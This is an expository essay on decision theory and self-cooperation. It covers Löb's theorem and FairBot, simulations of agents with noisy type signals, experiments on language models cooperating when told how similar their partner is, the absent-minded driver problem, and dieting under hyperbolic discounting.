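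A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows what they do. Suppose PA can prove the conditional statement "if PA proves S, then S is true". Then, by Löb's theorem, PA can also prove S itself. PA can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can also prove outright, which is surprising because the conditional seems to mean only that PA is trustworthy about S.

To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

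1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If PA proves B, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so by the first two steps both are true.
4. PA can establish step 3 itself, because that step follows from how the programs work.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

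With □ standing for "PA proves that" and ⊢ for provability in PA, the last two steps are:

PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and therefore PA ⊢ A ∧ B

Vladimir Slepnev found this result first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a shorter derivation for a FairBot that plays an identical copy, but the version above doesn't assume the two programs have the same code. They can be written in different languages and even use different systems of axioms, if those systems have enough in common. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since written computer-checked versions of such proofs in the language Lean.

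A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, both defect. Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

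Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate. If PA proves only true statements about programs, no such proof exists when the opponent will defect. An agent that cooperates because of an 80% match can be exploited, and it gets a payoff of 1 whenever the opponent defects.

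FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 7 when it could have earned 10. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the program that always cooperates, but it cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot. FairBot follows a different rule, so agents evidently don't have to be alike to cooperate.

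The programs need complete and reliable access to each other's code, and may need a lot of computing time. Barasz and colleagues call the set-up artificial and say it doesn't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. They also show that no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent could be designed to cooperate with every program except that one.

The result also supports the timeless theories less than it may seem to. If the other player has submitted FairBot, a player who follows CDT has good reason to submit it too, because her submission causally affects what the other program reads and earns her 7 instead of 4. She then has no further choice to make, so submitting a program is a binding device, like altering one's own program before the copying.

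### Agents that can only partly read each other

Topper's simulations replace full access to code with an unreliable signal. Of the 10,000 agents at the start, one third always cooperate, one third always defect (representing CDT), and one third follow FDT. Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents calculate that they should cooperate only if the signal indicates another FDT agent.

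In the first generation, the FDT agents have an expected payoff of 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. Agents with higher scores are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, so the FDT agents come to dominate. If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, they always defect and do exactly as well as the defectors. If it is right about 65% of the time, they eventually take over. They also take over when defectors outnumber them about nine to one at the start, but only if random mutations keep adding FDT agents until they meet each other often enough.

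The simulations show how valuable dependence between agents can be, but not whether similar agents have it. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal will make the same choice. Any group that followed the rule "cooperate with those who seem to be one of us" would earn the same payoffs, whatever its reason for doing so. The population also doesn't include a defector that imitates the FDT signal. Such a defector would get 10 from every FDT agent it fooled.

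### Language models told how similar they are

Language models are a natural place to look for similar agents, since many copies of one model may run at once and different models learn from much of the same text. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma when told how similar their partner is. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and gave it a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions. They also told it that the other agent could see the score. They sampled each decision ten times.

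When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows what happened when it did.

| Model | Rate of cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, and reaches 100% at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
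| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout and rises slowly |

Kundu and colleagues compare these results with a formal model in which the partner defects by default, and the score is the probability that it switches to cooperating if you cooperate. Cooperating is worth twice the score and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold for cooperating is a score of 50%. This agrees with the threshold of 0.75 for *p* above, because at both thresholds your cooperating raises the chance that your partner cooperates by 50 percentage points.

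Several results suggest that some of the models make a calculation like this one. When the researchers made a partner's cooperation more valuable, which lowered the threshold to 20% in one version and 10% in another, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating almost every time at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply to cooperating at a score of about 50%.

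Other results don't fit the calculation. In a public goods game with three players, the formal threshold is still 50%, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates when the similarity score was 60% or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. The researchers also tried the traveller's dilemma, which resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with more options, and two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Chicken, in which the score mattered mainly when it was low.

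### Why the models cooperate

Cooperation alone doesn't show that a model has reasoned about its link with its partner, since training might have made it generally kind. But general kindness doesn't explain these results well, because nearly all the models defected when the prompt left similarity out. Kundu and colleagues also had another language model classify the reasons the models gave. Maximizing the model's own payoff was an important reason in every setting, while concern for the players' joint payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, peaking at 96% of responses.

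The models may instead be repeating an argument from their training text, where Hofstadter's reasoning and discussions of it are easy to find. Some of them seem to do more than repeat it, because they adjust the argument when the payoffs change. But whether the argument applies seems to have little effect on their choices. In one control, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about how an agent will choose. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as noise, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about a quarter of the time and Gemma about two thirds. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

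The researchers then calculated real similarity scores from how often five of the models gave the same answers to sets of questions, and had the models play each other. With scores from a set of moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73, close to the 2 that full cooperation would bring. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, it was 1.02. So the same models cooperated or defected depending on which questions the researchers had used. A pact needs the models' choices in the game to depend on each other, and neither score measures that. Two models can give the same moral answers without any such dependence, just as two habitual defectors make the same choice independently.

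Even two instances of one model are not exact twins if they choose their words partly at random, as they did in these experiments. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time. Two instances choosing independently at that rate would make the same choice only 58% of the time.

Kundu and colleagues also mention experiments that test more directly how models play against themselves. Long and Teplica (2025) found that models contribute different amounts in a repeated public goods game when researchers tell them they are playing their own model instead of an unnamed AI. But repetition gives players other reasons to cooperate. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects its partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two are the same model. Such an expectation is closer to what the timeless theories require.

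The results don't show whether any model follows FDT rather than EDT, although Kundu and colleagues cite findings by Anthropic and others that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably. To separate the two theories, researchers could tell a model that its partner usually matches its choice only because both are biased towards the first option on a list. A model that treats any match as evidence might still cooperate. A model that follows FDT would defect, because its reasoning would have no connection to its partner's choice.

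## One agent at two times it cannot tell apart: the absent-minded driver

An agent that forgets its earlier choices may face the same choice twice without knowing it. It has the same information both times, so it reasons the same way, as the identical twins did. But each twin wanted money for itself, whereas the forgetful agent's two decisions lead to a single payoff, which it cares about equally at both times.

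*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

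Computer scientists study such cases because software can be in the driver's position. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a program that runs in many places at once and an AI system that acts in the real world without knowing how it acted in an earlier simulated test.

### The best plan

If the driver can't randomize, he can only plan to leave at every exit, which is worth 0, or at none, which is worth 1. He can't plan to get home, because that takes different acts at the two exits. The twins couldn't press different buttons for the same reason. Tossing a coin at each exit helps. He then gets home a quarter of the time and ends up at the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. Tossing it once in the bar wouldn't help, since it would only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1.

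He can do slightly better with a biased coin. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, the trip is worth:

V(p) = 0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the trip is worth 4/3. In nine typical trips, he leaves at the first exit three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times, for a total payoff of 12.

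### What changes at the wheel

When the driver comes to an exit, he learns nothing new, because he knew he would come to one. Unlike the saver, he still values every outcome as he did when he made the plan. But he can now ask which exit he is at. In those nine trips he makes nine decisions at the first exit and six at the second, so he assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. In general, if he continues with probability *q*, the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + *q*).

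Suppose he now reconsiders, and treats his choice of *p* as settling what he does from here on. If this is the first exit, *p* applies to both exits and the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, only one decision remains, and the rest of the trip is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff seems to be:

W(p) = [1/(1 + q)] × (4p − 3p²) + [q/(1 + q)] × (4 − 3p)

With *q* at 2/3, keeping to the plan seems to be worth 1.6 and continuing with probability 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, so he is tempted to exit more often than he planned. But if he continues with probability 1/3 at every exit, his trips are worth only 1 on average.

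If he gives in, his beliefs change too. A driver who continues only a third of the time should be more confident that he is at the first exit, which makes continuing look better again. For a given *q*, W(p) is highest at p = (4 − 3q)/6, so the driver has reason to keep revising his choice until *p* and *q* are equal, at 4/9. His expected payoff is then 4(4/9) − 3(4/9)², which is 32/27, or about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent strategy, although the driver would have rejected it when planning in the bar.

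### Counting the second exit twice

We can see what went wrong by working out how a small rise in *p* at each exit changes the value of the trip. At the first exit, the rise adds 4 − 3q per unit of *p*, because a driver who passes that exit can expect 4 − 3q instead of 0. At the second, it subtracts 3q per unit, because he gets there with probability *q* and loses 3 if he drives on instead of going home. These effects add up to 4 − 6q, the same slope as before, which is zero at 2/3.

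The driver gets a different total when he calculates at the wheel. If we leave out the common factor 1/(1 + q), the chance of being at the first exit contributes 4 − 6q, which already includes the effect at the second exit. The chance of being at the second exit contributes another −3q. The total is 4 − 9q, which is zero at q = 4/9. The driver has counted the second exit once because he would control it from the first, and again because he might already be there. Leaving is the right choice at the second exit, so counting that exit twice makes him leave too often.

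### Changing one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote that paper's main claim, that a driver at one exit "can determine the action only there". He expects to reason the same way at the other exit but treats his action at that exit as fixed.

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* sets out the calculation. Let *p* be the probability of continuing at this exit and *q* the probability at the other one. If this is the first exit, he can expect p(4 − 3q). If it is the second, he can expect 4 − 3p. The average is:

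U(p) = [p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q)

Its slope in *p* is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If *q* is below 2/3, he should continue at this exit with probability 1, and if *q* is above 2/3, he should leave with probability 1. At exactly 2/3 he has no reason to change, because leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5 and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Piccione and Rubinstein described this approach in their original paper and proved that the best plan always passes the test in this problem and in others like it.

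The reasoning is causal, since it changes one act and holds everything else fixed. An agent that follows CDT can therefore keep this pact with itself, although it would break the pact with its twin. Unlike a twin, the driver gains nothing by departing from the best plan at one exit, because he wants the same outcome at the wheel as he did when he planned the trip.

Still, the test gives the driver little guidance, because at *q* = 2/3 every choice of *p* is equally good. He has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than, say, 1/2. If he cannot randomize, he has no stable plan. If he plans always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now is worth 2 on average, while continuing is worth 1. If he plans always to leave, he must be at the first exit, and he would get 4 by driving on and leaving at the next one.

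A plan can also be bad even when changing a single decision wouldn't improve it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a road with three exits, where leaving at the third is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0. A driver who always leaves gets 0. If he changed one decision, he would leave at the second exit and still get 0. Yet if he continued with probability 2/3 at every exit, he would get 8/9 on average.

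Aumann, Hart and Perry give their own example with more than one stable plan. Leaving at the three exits pays 7, 0 and 22, and driving past them all pays 2. The best plan is always to leave, which pays 7. Continuing half the time is also stable but pays only 6.5 on average. In *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren (2021) points out that a driver who averages over the exits where he might be will value this worse plan at 50/7, or about 7.14, and so prefer it. Aumann, Hart and Perry answer that the absent-minded driver cannot coordinate with himself on the road, so he can choose between stable plans only before he sets out.

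dadadarren finds this ad hoc, because the driver could pick the plan with the highest score each time he reached an exit. That seems right, but the score itself is misleading. It counts a trip once for every exit the driver reaches, although each trip pays only once. A driver who corrected the score could choose the best plan even on the road. If he instead relies on what he settled in the bar, he needs a meeting beforehand, which a timeless pact is supposed to do without.

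Piccione and Rubinstein's more basic objection is to treating a driver's change of mind as a single event that gives no evidence about his later behaviour, when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, separates the two decisions further by recasting the problem as a game between two agents, either of whom may act first. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that one agent could then always leave while the other always continued, for an average payoff of 2. No single driver can achieve this, because he can't tell which of the two agents he is.

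### Keeping the plan

UDT gives the driver the same answer on the road as when he plans in the bar. In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai represents the trip as a short program that runs the driver's decision procedure on one random string at the first exit and another at the second. The payoff is 0 if the procedure outputs "exit" for the first string, 4 if it does so only for the second, and 1 otherwise. The procedure finds the rule with the highest average payoff over all pairs of strings, and so outputs "exit" for a third of the strings.

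The calculation doesn't represent which exit the driver has reached, so he can't count either exit twice. He also doesn't have to remember a plan, because he could work out the answer at an exit even if he had never thought about the problem before. Without a coin, he would compare always continuing with always leaving, and continue. Dai complains that Aumann, Hart and Perry never argue against this solution.

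The driver still has good reason to ask where he is, for instance if a passenger offers him a bet on it. One commenter on Dai's post grants that UDT gets the right answer, but finds it unsatisfying as an account of belief because it never uses the probability of being at the first exit. If that probability is meaningful, the driver should be able to use it without reaching the wrong answer.

### Matching beliefs to control

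It is possible, but the right way to count depends on what the driver thinks he controls. The same issue arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, "thirders" say the probability of heads is 1/3, since one in three wakings follows heads. "Halfers" say it is still 1/2, since she knew she would wake whichever way the coin landed.

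Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues describe two combinations for which the best plan is always stable: CDT with a generalized form of thirding, which counts every decision, and EDT with a form of halving that counts each possible course of events once, however many decisions it contains. An evidential driver who reasons in the second way assumes his choice applies at both exits. Every trip reaches the first exit, so reaching an exit rules out none of them, and he values a plan at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar.

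The table shows how often the driver continues under each combination, and what his trips are then worth.

| What he thinks he controls | If he counts decisions | If he counts trips |
|---|---|---|
| This exit only | 2/3, worth 1.33 | About 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Both exits | About 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

The figure of 0.53 comes from another comment on Dai's post. A driver who counts decisions and also assumes he controls both exits maximizes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This counts long trips twice, which gives them too much weight. The commenter notes that the quantity is right for judging bets on the payoff when someone offers a separate bet at each exit, but not for choosing a plan. The driver who counts trips but controls only one exit makes the opposite mistake. He underestimates the chance that he is at the second exit, and drives on too often.

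These losses are small, but a mismatch can also reverse a choice between two options. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), an agent wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Choosing "left" pays 5 after heads, and choosing "right" pays 2 at each waking after tails. In advance, left is worth 2.5 and right is worth 2. An evidential thirder values left at 1/3 × 5, or 5/3, and right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or 8/3. She chooses right because she counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

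A causal halfer can lose money too. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet, offered at every waking, that would pay $1.10 after heads and cost $1 after tails in this set-up. She gives heads and tails equal probability, so each bet looks worth 5 cents to her. But she accepts twice after tails, so she loses 45 cents on average. An evidential halfer realizes that accepting once means accepting every time, so she refuses.

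Of the two good combinations, the evidential one rules out more plans. On the road with three exits, always leaving is stable for a causal driver but not for an evidential one, who sees that randomizing at every exit would be worth more than 0. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues show that when an agent can't tell any of its decisions apart, only the best plans are stable on the evidential approach. An agent that can tell some of its situations apart may still settle on a worse plan, because in each situation it treats its choices in the others as fixed.

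Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal approach to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating you, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. At even odds, taking one box has an expected payoff $499,500 higher than taking both, because if you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues find suitable beliefs of this kind for many predictors and imperfect copies, as long as the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's own policy. If it can change abruptly, then in some cases no reasonable belief about where the agent is will reconcile CDT with the best plan.

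## A person who faces the same temptation every day

Someone who passes a pizza place every afternoon is in a harder position than the absent-minded driver, who wanted the same thing at both exits. She remembers yesterday and knows what day it is, and each day she wants to eat pizza now and start her diet tomorrow.

In 2011 the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz described how he broke a habit of buying garlic knots on his walk home from class. One day he reasoned that whatever he chose then, he would also choose on every other day in the same circumstances. He therefore asked whether he would give up all the knots in exchange for feeling, right then, the full benefit of never having eaten them, rather than weighing one snack against its tiny effect on his weight. The answer was clearly yes, and he never bought a snack there again. He later made similar rules for his other meals and lost about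 100 pounds.

Critics of TDT often ask where anyone could find another agent who follows it. Mowshowitz replied, "You can be that other agent". His story illustrates the idea but is not evidence that the method works. He said that diets like his almost never succeed.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The saver gave half weight to everything after today. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, report that a smoother curve fits the choices of people and animals better. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls with delay as follows:

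value = A / (1 + k × D)

*A* is what the reward would be worth immediately, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures impatience.

Suppose a snack is worth 5 when she eats it, and refusing it brings a benefit worth 8 the next day. Let *D* be in days and *k* be 1. Today the snack is worth 5 and refusing it is worth 8/2, or 4, so she eats it. A snack ten days from now is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and refusing it is worth 8/12, or 0.67, so she plans to refuse that one. She even plans to refuse tomorrow's, because refusing it is worth 8/3, or 2.67, and eating it is worth 5/2, or 2.5.

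Now suppose today's choice settled what she did for five days in a row.

Eating: 5 + 5/2 + 5/3 + 5/4 + 5/5 = 11.42

Refusing: 8/2 + 8/3 + 8/4 + 8/5 + 8/6 = 11.6

Refusing wins narrowly. With four linked days, eating would still have won by 10.42 to 10.27. Linking helps because her discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra day's delay greatly reduces the value of a reward due today but only slightly reduces the value of one due next week. Linking would not help someone who discounted at a constant rate. If each day of delay halved a reward's value, eating would beat refusing by 5 to 4 on a single day, and in the same ratio over any number of days.

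### Today against the other days

Nothing forces her to make the same choice on all five days. Today she would most like to eat now and refuse on the other four days, which is worth 12.6 to her.

| | She refuses on the later days | She eats on the later days |
|---|---|---|
| **She refuses today** | 11.6 | 10.42 |
| **She eats today** | 12.6 | 11.42 |

Eating today is better by 1 whatever she does later, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If she always looks five days ahead, she will face the same table tomorrow. Judged from any of those days, eating every day is worse for her than refusing every day.

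This problem treats the same person at different moments as separate decision-makers, which philosophers call time-slices. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes the same conflict in saving for retirement. Each time-slice wants a comfortable old age but would prefer that later ones do the saving. *On Defecting On Yourself*, a LessWrong post, retells Ainslie's case of a sober alcoholic who would most like to have one last binge and quit tomorrow. But if he drinks today, he has less reason to believe he will quit tomorrow. According to the post, the only stable patterns are never drinking and always giving in.

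### What could connect the days

Ainslie, a psychiatrist, thinks today's act matters as a precedent. A person who knows that her preferences shift can best predict how she will handle tomorrow's temptation by seeing how she handles today's. If she is dieting and gives in today, she expects to give in tomorrow too, and the slimness she hoped for no longer seems likely enough to be worth any sacrifice. Ainslie calls this intertemporal bargaining, although her successive selves don't exchange offers. Ainslie and Monterosso point out that her later selves can't punish an earlier one either. They respond to what they now expect of themselves.

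The example shows how strong this link has to be. By today's valuation, she loses 1 by refusing today and gains 1.18 if she refuses on the four later days instead of eating. Refusing today is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that she will refuse on all four later days, rather than eat on all of them, by at least about 85 percentage points. If she looks 30 days ahead, 19 points are enough, so even a weak link can sustain the pact if she cares about a long enough future.

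The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, turn Ainslie's idea into a model of a person's reputation with herself. She has either a strong will or a weak one, but doesn't know which. She learns the answer only in the grip of a craving, and afterwards she can't recall how strong the craving was, though she may recall whether she gave in. In the simplest version there are two periods, and a weak-willed person can have reason to resist in the first one only if:

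c/β − (B − b) ≤ δ × λ × (V₁ − V₀)

Here *c* is the discomfort of resisting, and β is her strength of will, a number below 1 that makes the discomfort seem larger. B − b is what she gains later by resisting. The left side is how much worse resisting seems than giving in. On the right, V₁ − V₀ is how much better the next period will go if she still trusts herself enough to try, λ is the probability that she would remember a lapse, and δ is an ordinary discount factor. Suppose resisting seems worse by 0.2, trusting herself is worth 0.5, and δ is 1. She has reason to resist only if she is at least 40% likely to remember giving in.

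TDT connects the days even if today's act doesn't influence tomorrow's. Each day, the same person weighs the same snack against the same benefit, using the same formula with a different "now". If these daily calculations are a single computation, as the twins' were, the output "refuse" is worth 11.6 and the output "eat" is worth 11.42, so she refuses.

On Ainslie's account, and on Bénabou and Tirole's, today's act changes what she later believes about herself, and those beliefs change what she does. These effects are causal, so even an agent that follows CDT could refuse the snack because of them. Both accounts would differ from TDT if she forgot each day's choice overnight. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse that she is sure to forget does not damage her reputation, so a weak-willed person gives in. Under TDT, forgetting makes no difference, because tomorrow she will reason the same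 way whether or not she remembers today.

### After a lapse

Suppose she gives in once. Ainslie and Monterosso expect this to lead to more lapses, because it makes her less confident that she will resist in future, and she was weighing that confidence against the craving. To save the rest of her diet, she may decide that the lapse was a special case, because she can't resist when she is out with friends. She then has no reason to expect restraint in their company, so she gives in whenever she is with them.

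In Bénabou and Tirole's model, too, a lapse that she remembers can end her efforts.

TDT gives her less reason to despair after a lapse. If the lapse didn't come from her reasoning, it is like a broken button in one twin's room, and refusing is still her best choice tomorrow. If it did, she should expect more lapses, but the cause would be her reasoning rather than this lapse.

People who try to live by TDT may find it unforgiving. A commenter on *TDT for Humans*, a post from a LessWrong series on self-improvement, warns that treating every act as a sign of what kind of person you are can be crushing. If you miss the gym once, you take it as proof that you are someone who doesn't go, which makes it harder to go next time. The commenter thinks people caught in this spiral first need to learn that missing one session doesn't show what kind of person they are.

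### On the last day

Ainslie and Monterosso imagine an angel who tells a smoker that she is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, today's cigarette seems harmless. She smokes today in both cases, so refusing is worth the effort only while she is uncertain whether she will smoke in the future.

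Someone who refuses only to set a precedent will give in on a day she knows is the last. If she is certain to eat on Friday, refusing on Thursday sets no precedent for Friday, so she eats on Thursday too, and so on back to Monday. Bénabou and Tirole's model avoids this collapse because the person is uncertain about her own willpower. A weak-willed person gives in during the last period, but she may resist before that to protect her reputation with herself.

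TDT doesn't give her a reason to refuse on the last day either, if she knows it is the last, because the choice is again between 5 and 4, with no later days to add. If the sequence lasts only five days, the pact is at risk by the second day, when four days remain and eating is worth 10.42 while refusing is worth 10.27. The pact is easier to keep if she knows of no last day. An agent that follows UDT could refuse even on the last day if it judged the plan by the values it had before the first day, when refusing every snack looked best.

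### When the days differ

No two days are exactly alike, so she has to decide which differences count. Under TDT, a difference matters only if it changes how she reasons, just as the colour of the room didn't matter for the twins. But her reasoning does change from day to day. *TDT for Humans* points out that a person's values vary with their mood, so a commitment made in one mood can't bind them in another. It also says that each act slightly changes the person who performs it, and that people are good at redefining a "similar situation" to escape a commitment.

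The post's author raises a further difficulty in a reply to a comment. Someone on a diet thinks consciously about only a small fraction of what she eats. The days when she works through the argument for refusing are therefore unlike most of the days the argument is supposed to cover.

*TDT for Humans* suggests the weaker rule of acting as if each decision brought 10% of the value of making it every time. In the example above, a link of ten percentage points would be enough only if she looked about 160 days ahead.

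For Ainslie and Monterosso, what matters is whether she will later see today's choice as a lapse. A rule therefore works best if it draws a clear line, such as no snacks at all, because she can always tell whether she has kept it. But she may keep such a rule long after it has stopped helping her, or neglect things she can't easily count, as a miser does.

Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar result. If she can reliably remember that a day really was exceptional, she may be able to follow a flexible rule that allows exceptions. The rule fails if she can always make up an excuse afterwards. She may then give in too often, or she may resist even when resisting isn't worthwhile, for fear of looking weak to herself. Bénabou and Tirole count some workaholics and anorexics as examples of this excessive resistance.

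TDT should make her less rigid. She can ask what would happen if she ate cake on every birthday, and adopt that exception if it is worth having every time. But she may have to answer this question with the cake in front of her, when temptation could bias her answer.

### Does she owe anything to her past self?

Writers sometimes use "bargaining between selves" to mean more than prediction. The philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses a person who is invited to a conference in a beautiful city. Beforehand, she most wants to go and work in the evenings, but she would rather stay at home than go and spend her evenings at the beach. Once she is there, she will prefer the beach. She foresees this and stays at home, although even her tempted later self would have preferred going and working to not going. The proposed solution is a deal in which her earlier self agrees to go and her later self agrees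 to work.

Thoma doubts that the later self has any reason to keep this deal. If the two selves are like different people, the later one never agreed to it, like a farmer whose neighbour harvests her field while she naps and then expects help in return. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind about working in the evenings, and people who change their minds are normally free to change their plans.

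This is a strong objection to the idea that she owes something to her past self, but the daily pact doesn't depend on her owing anything. She refuses today's snack because of what she expects from the days ahead, which she still cares about while she is hungry. At the conference, by contrast, she has already received the benefit of the deal by the time she has to work.

### Experiments on linked choices

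Bénabou and Tirole describe the most direct test of linking, an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello published in 2001. For each participant, the researchers first found two sums of money for which delaying both reversed the participant's preference. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. The researchers then offered the immediate choice again under one of three conditions.

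| What the researchers told participants | Share who switched to waiting |
|---|---|
| The same choice will come up again in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and you may choose differently each time | 33% |
| The same, with a suggestion that today's choice is the best guide to the later ones | 46% |
| Today's choice settles all five | 84% |

The difference between 33% and 46% was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the suggestion had any effect. In the third condition, where all five choices had to be the same, most participants preferred to wait. But that condition was a binding device, because participants couldn't change their minds later, and most took the money straight away when they could.

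Other experiments also find that bundling works. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covers four bundling experiments, three of which reduced discounting. In two of them, suggesting a link between choices helped, and forcing one helped more. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, bundling had a larger effect on how cigarette smokers valued future losses than on how they valued future gains. That may matter for real temptations, which often lead to delayed losses such as poor health.

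Ainslie and Monterosso found the effect in rats too. All eight rats accepted longer delays for sugar water when one choice fixed the reward for three trials in a row. This fits what adding up hyperbolically discounted values would predict, but it is weak evidence about willpower, since the rats had no later choices to make.

Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that thinking about future choices can have the opposite effect. In their first experiment, 80 students chose a free film rental. When they thought this was their only choice, 57.5% took a lowbrow film over a more demanding one, compared with 80% when they knew they would choose again the following week. Four further experiments gave similar results with magazines, snacks and money. In the money experiment, 132 business students chose between 100 rupees now and 175 rupees in two weeks. The share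 who took the 100 rupees rose from 37% to 65% when they knew they would have the same choice again a month later.

Khan and Dhar think this happens because people expect to behave better next time, which makes them feel less guilty now. In one group of women asked which magazine they would choose the following week, 67% predicted a serious one. In a comparable group that made the choice a week later, only 36% chose a serious one.

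An experiment tested the explanation by offering 160 women a cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt and varying what the women knew about the next week.

| What participants knew about next week's snack | Share who chose the cookie now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
| They would choose again | 70% |
| It would be a yogurt | 90% |
| It would be a cookie | 42.5% |

Both of the angel's messages should make smoking more attractive, but here only the promise of a yogurt led more women to take the cookie. Apparently those who took it weren't just responding to the fact that today's choice no longer set a precedent. Many seem to have wanted to indulge today and behave well later, the outcome worth 12.6 in the example, and they were most willing to indulge when someone else guaranteed the good behaviour.

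In another experiment, Khan and Dhar told some participants that today's choice was the best indicator of next week's. The share choosing the cookie fell from 90% to 53%, compared with 47% among people who knew of no second choice. Believing in the link removed an excuse for indulging, but it didn't make people more restrained than those considering a single snack. This is not surprising with only two choices, since in the worked example eating still scores higher over two linked days, by 7.5 to 6.67.

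It is also uncertain how often people's preferences really reverse. Ainslie and Monterosso cite a study in which more than 90% of participants switched from the smaller, earlier sum to the larger, later one when both were moved further into the future. Dean (2022), in the lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control*, explains that people may take money today because they doubt that the experimenter will remember to pay them later. Studies that remove this doubt, such as one that sent surveyors to the same households in urban Mali every week, generally find little bias towards the present.

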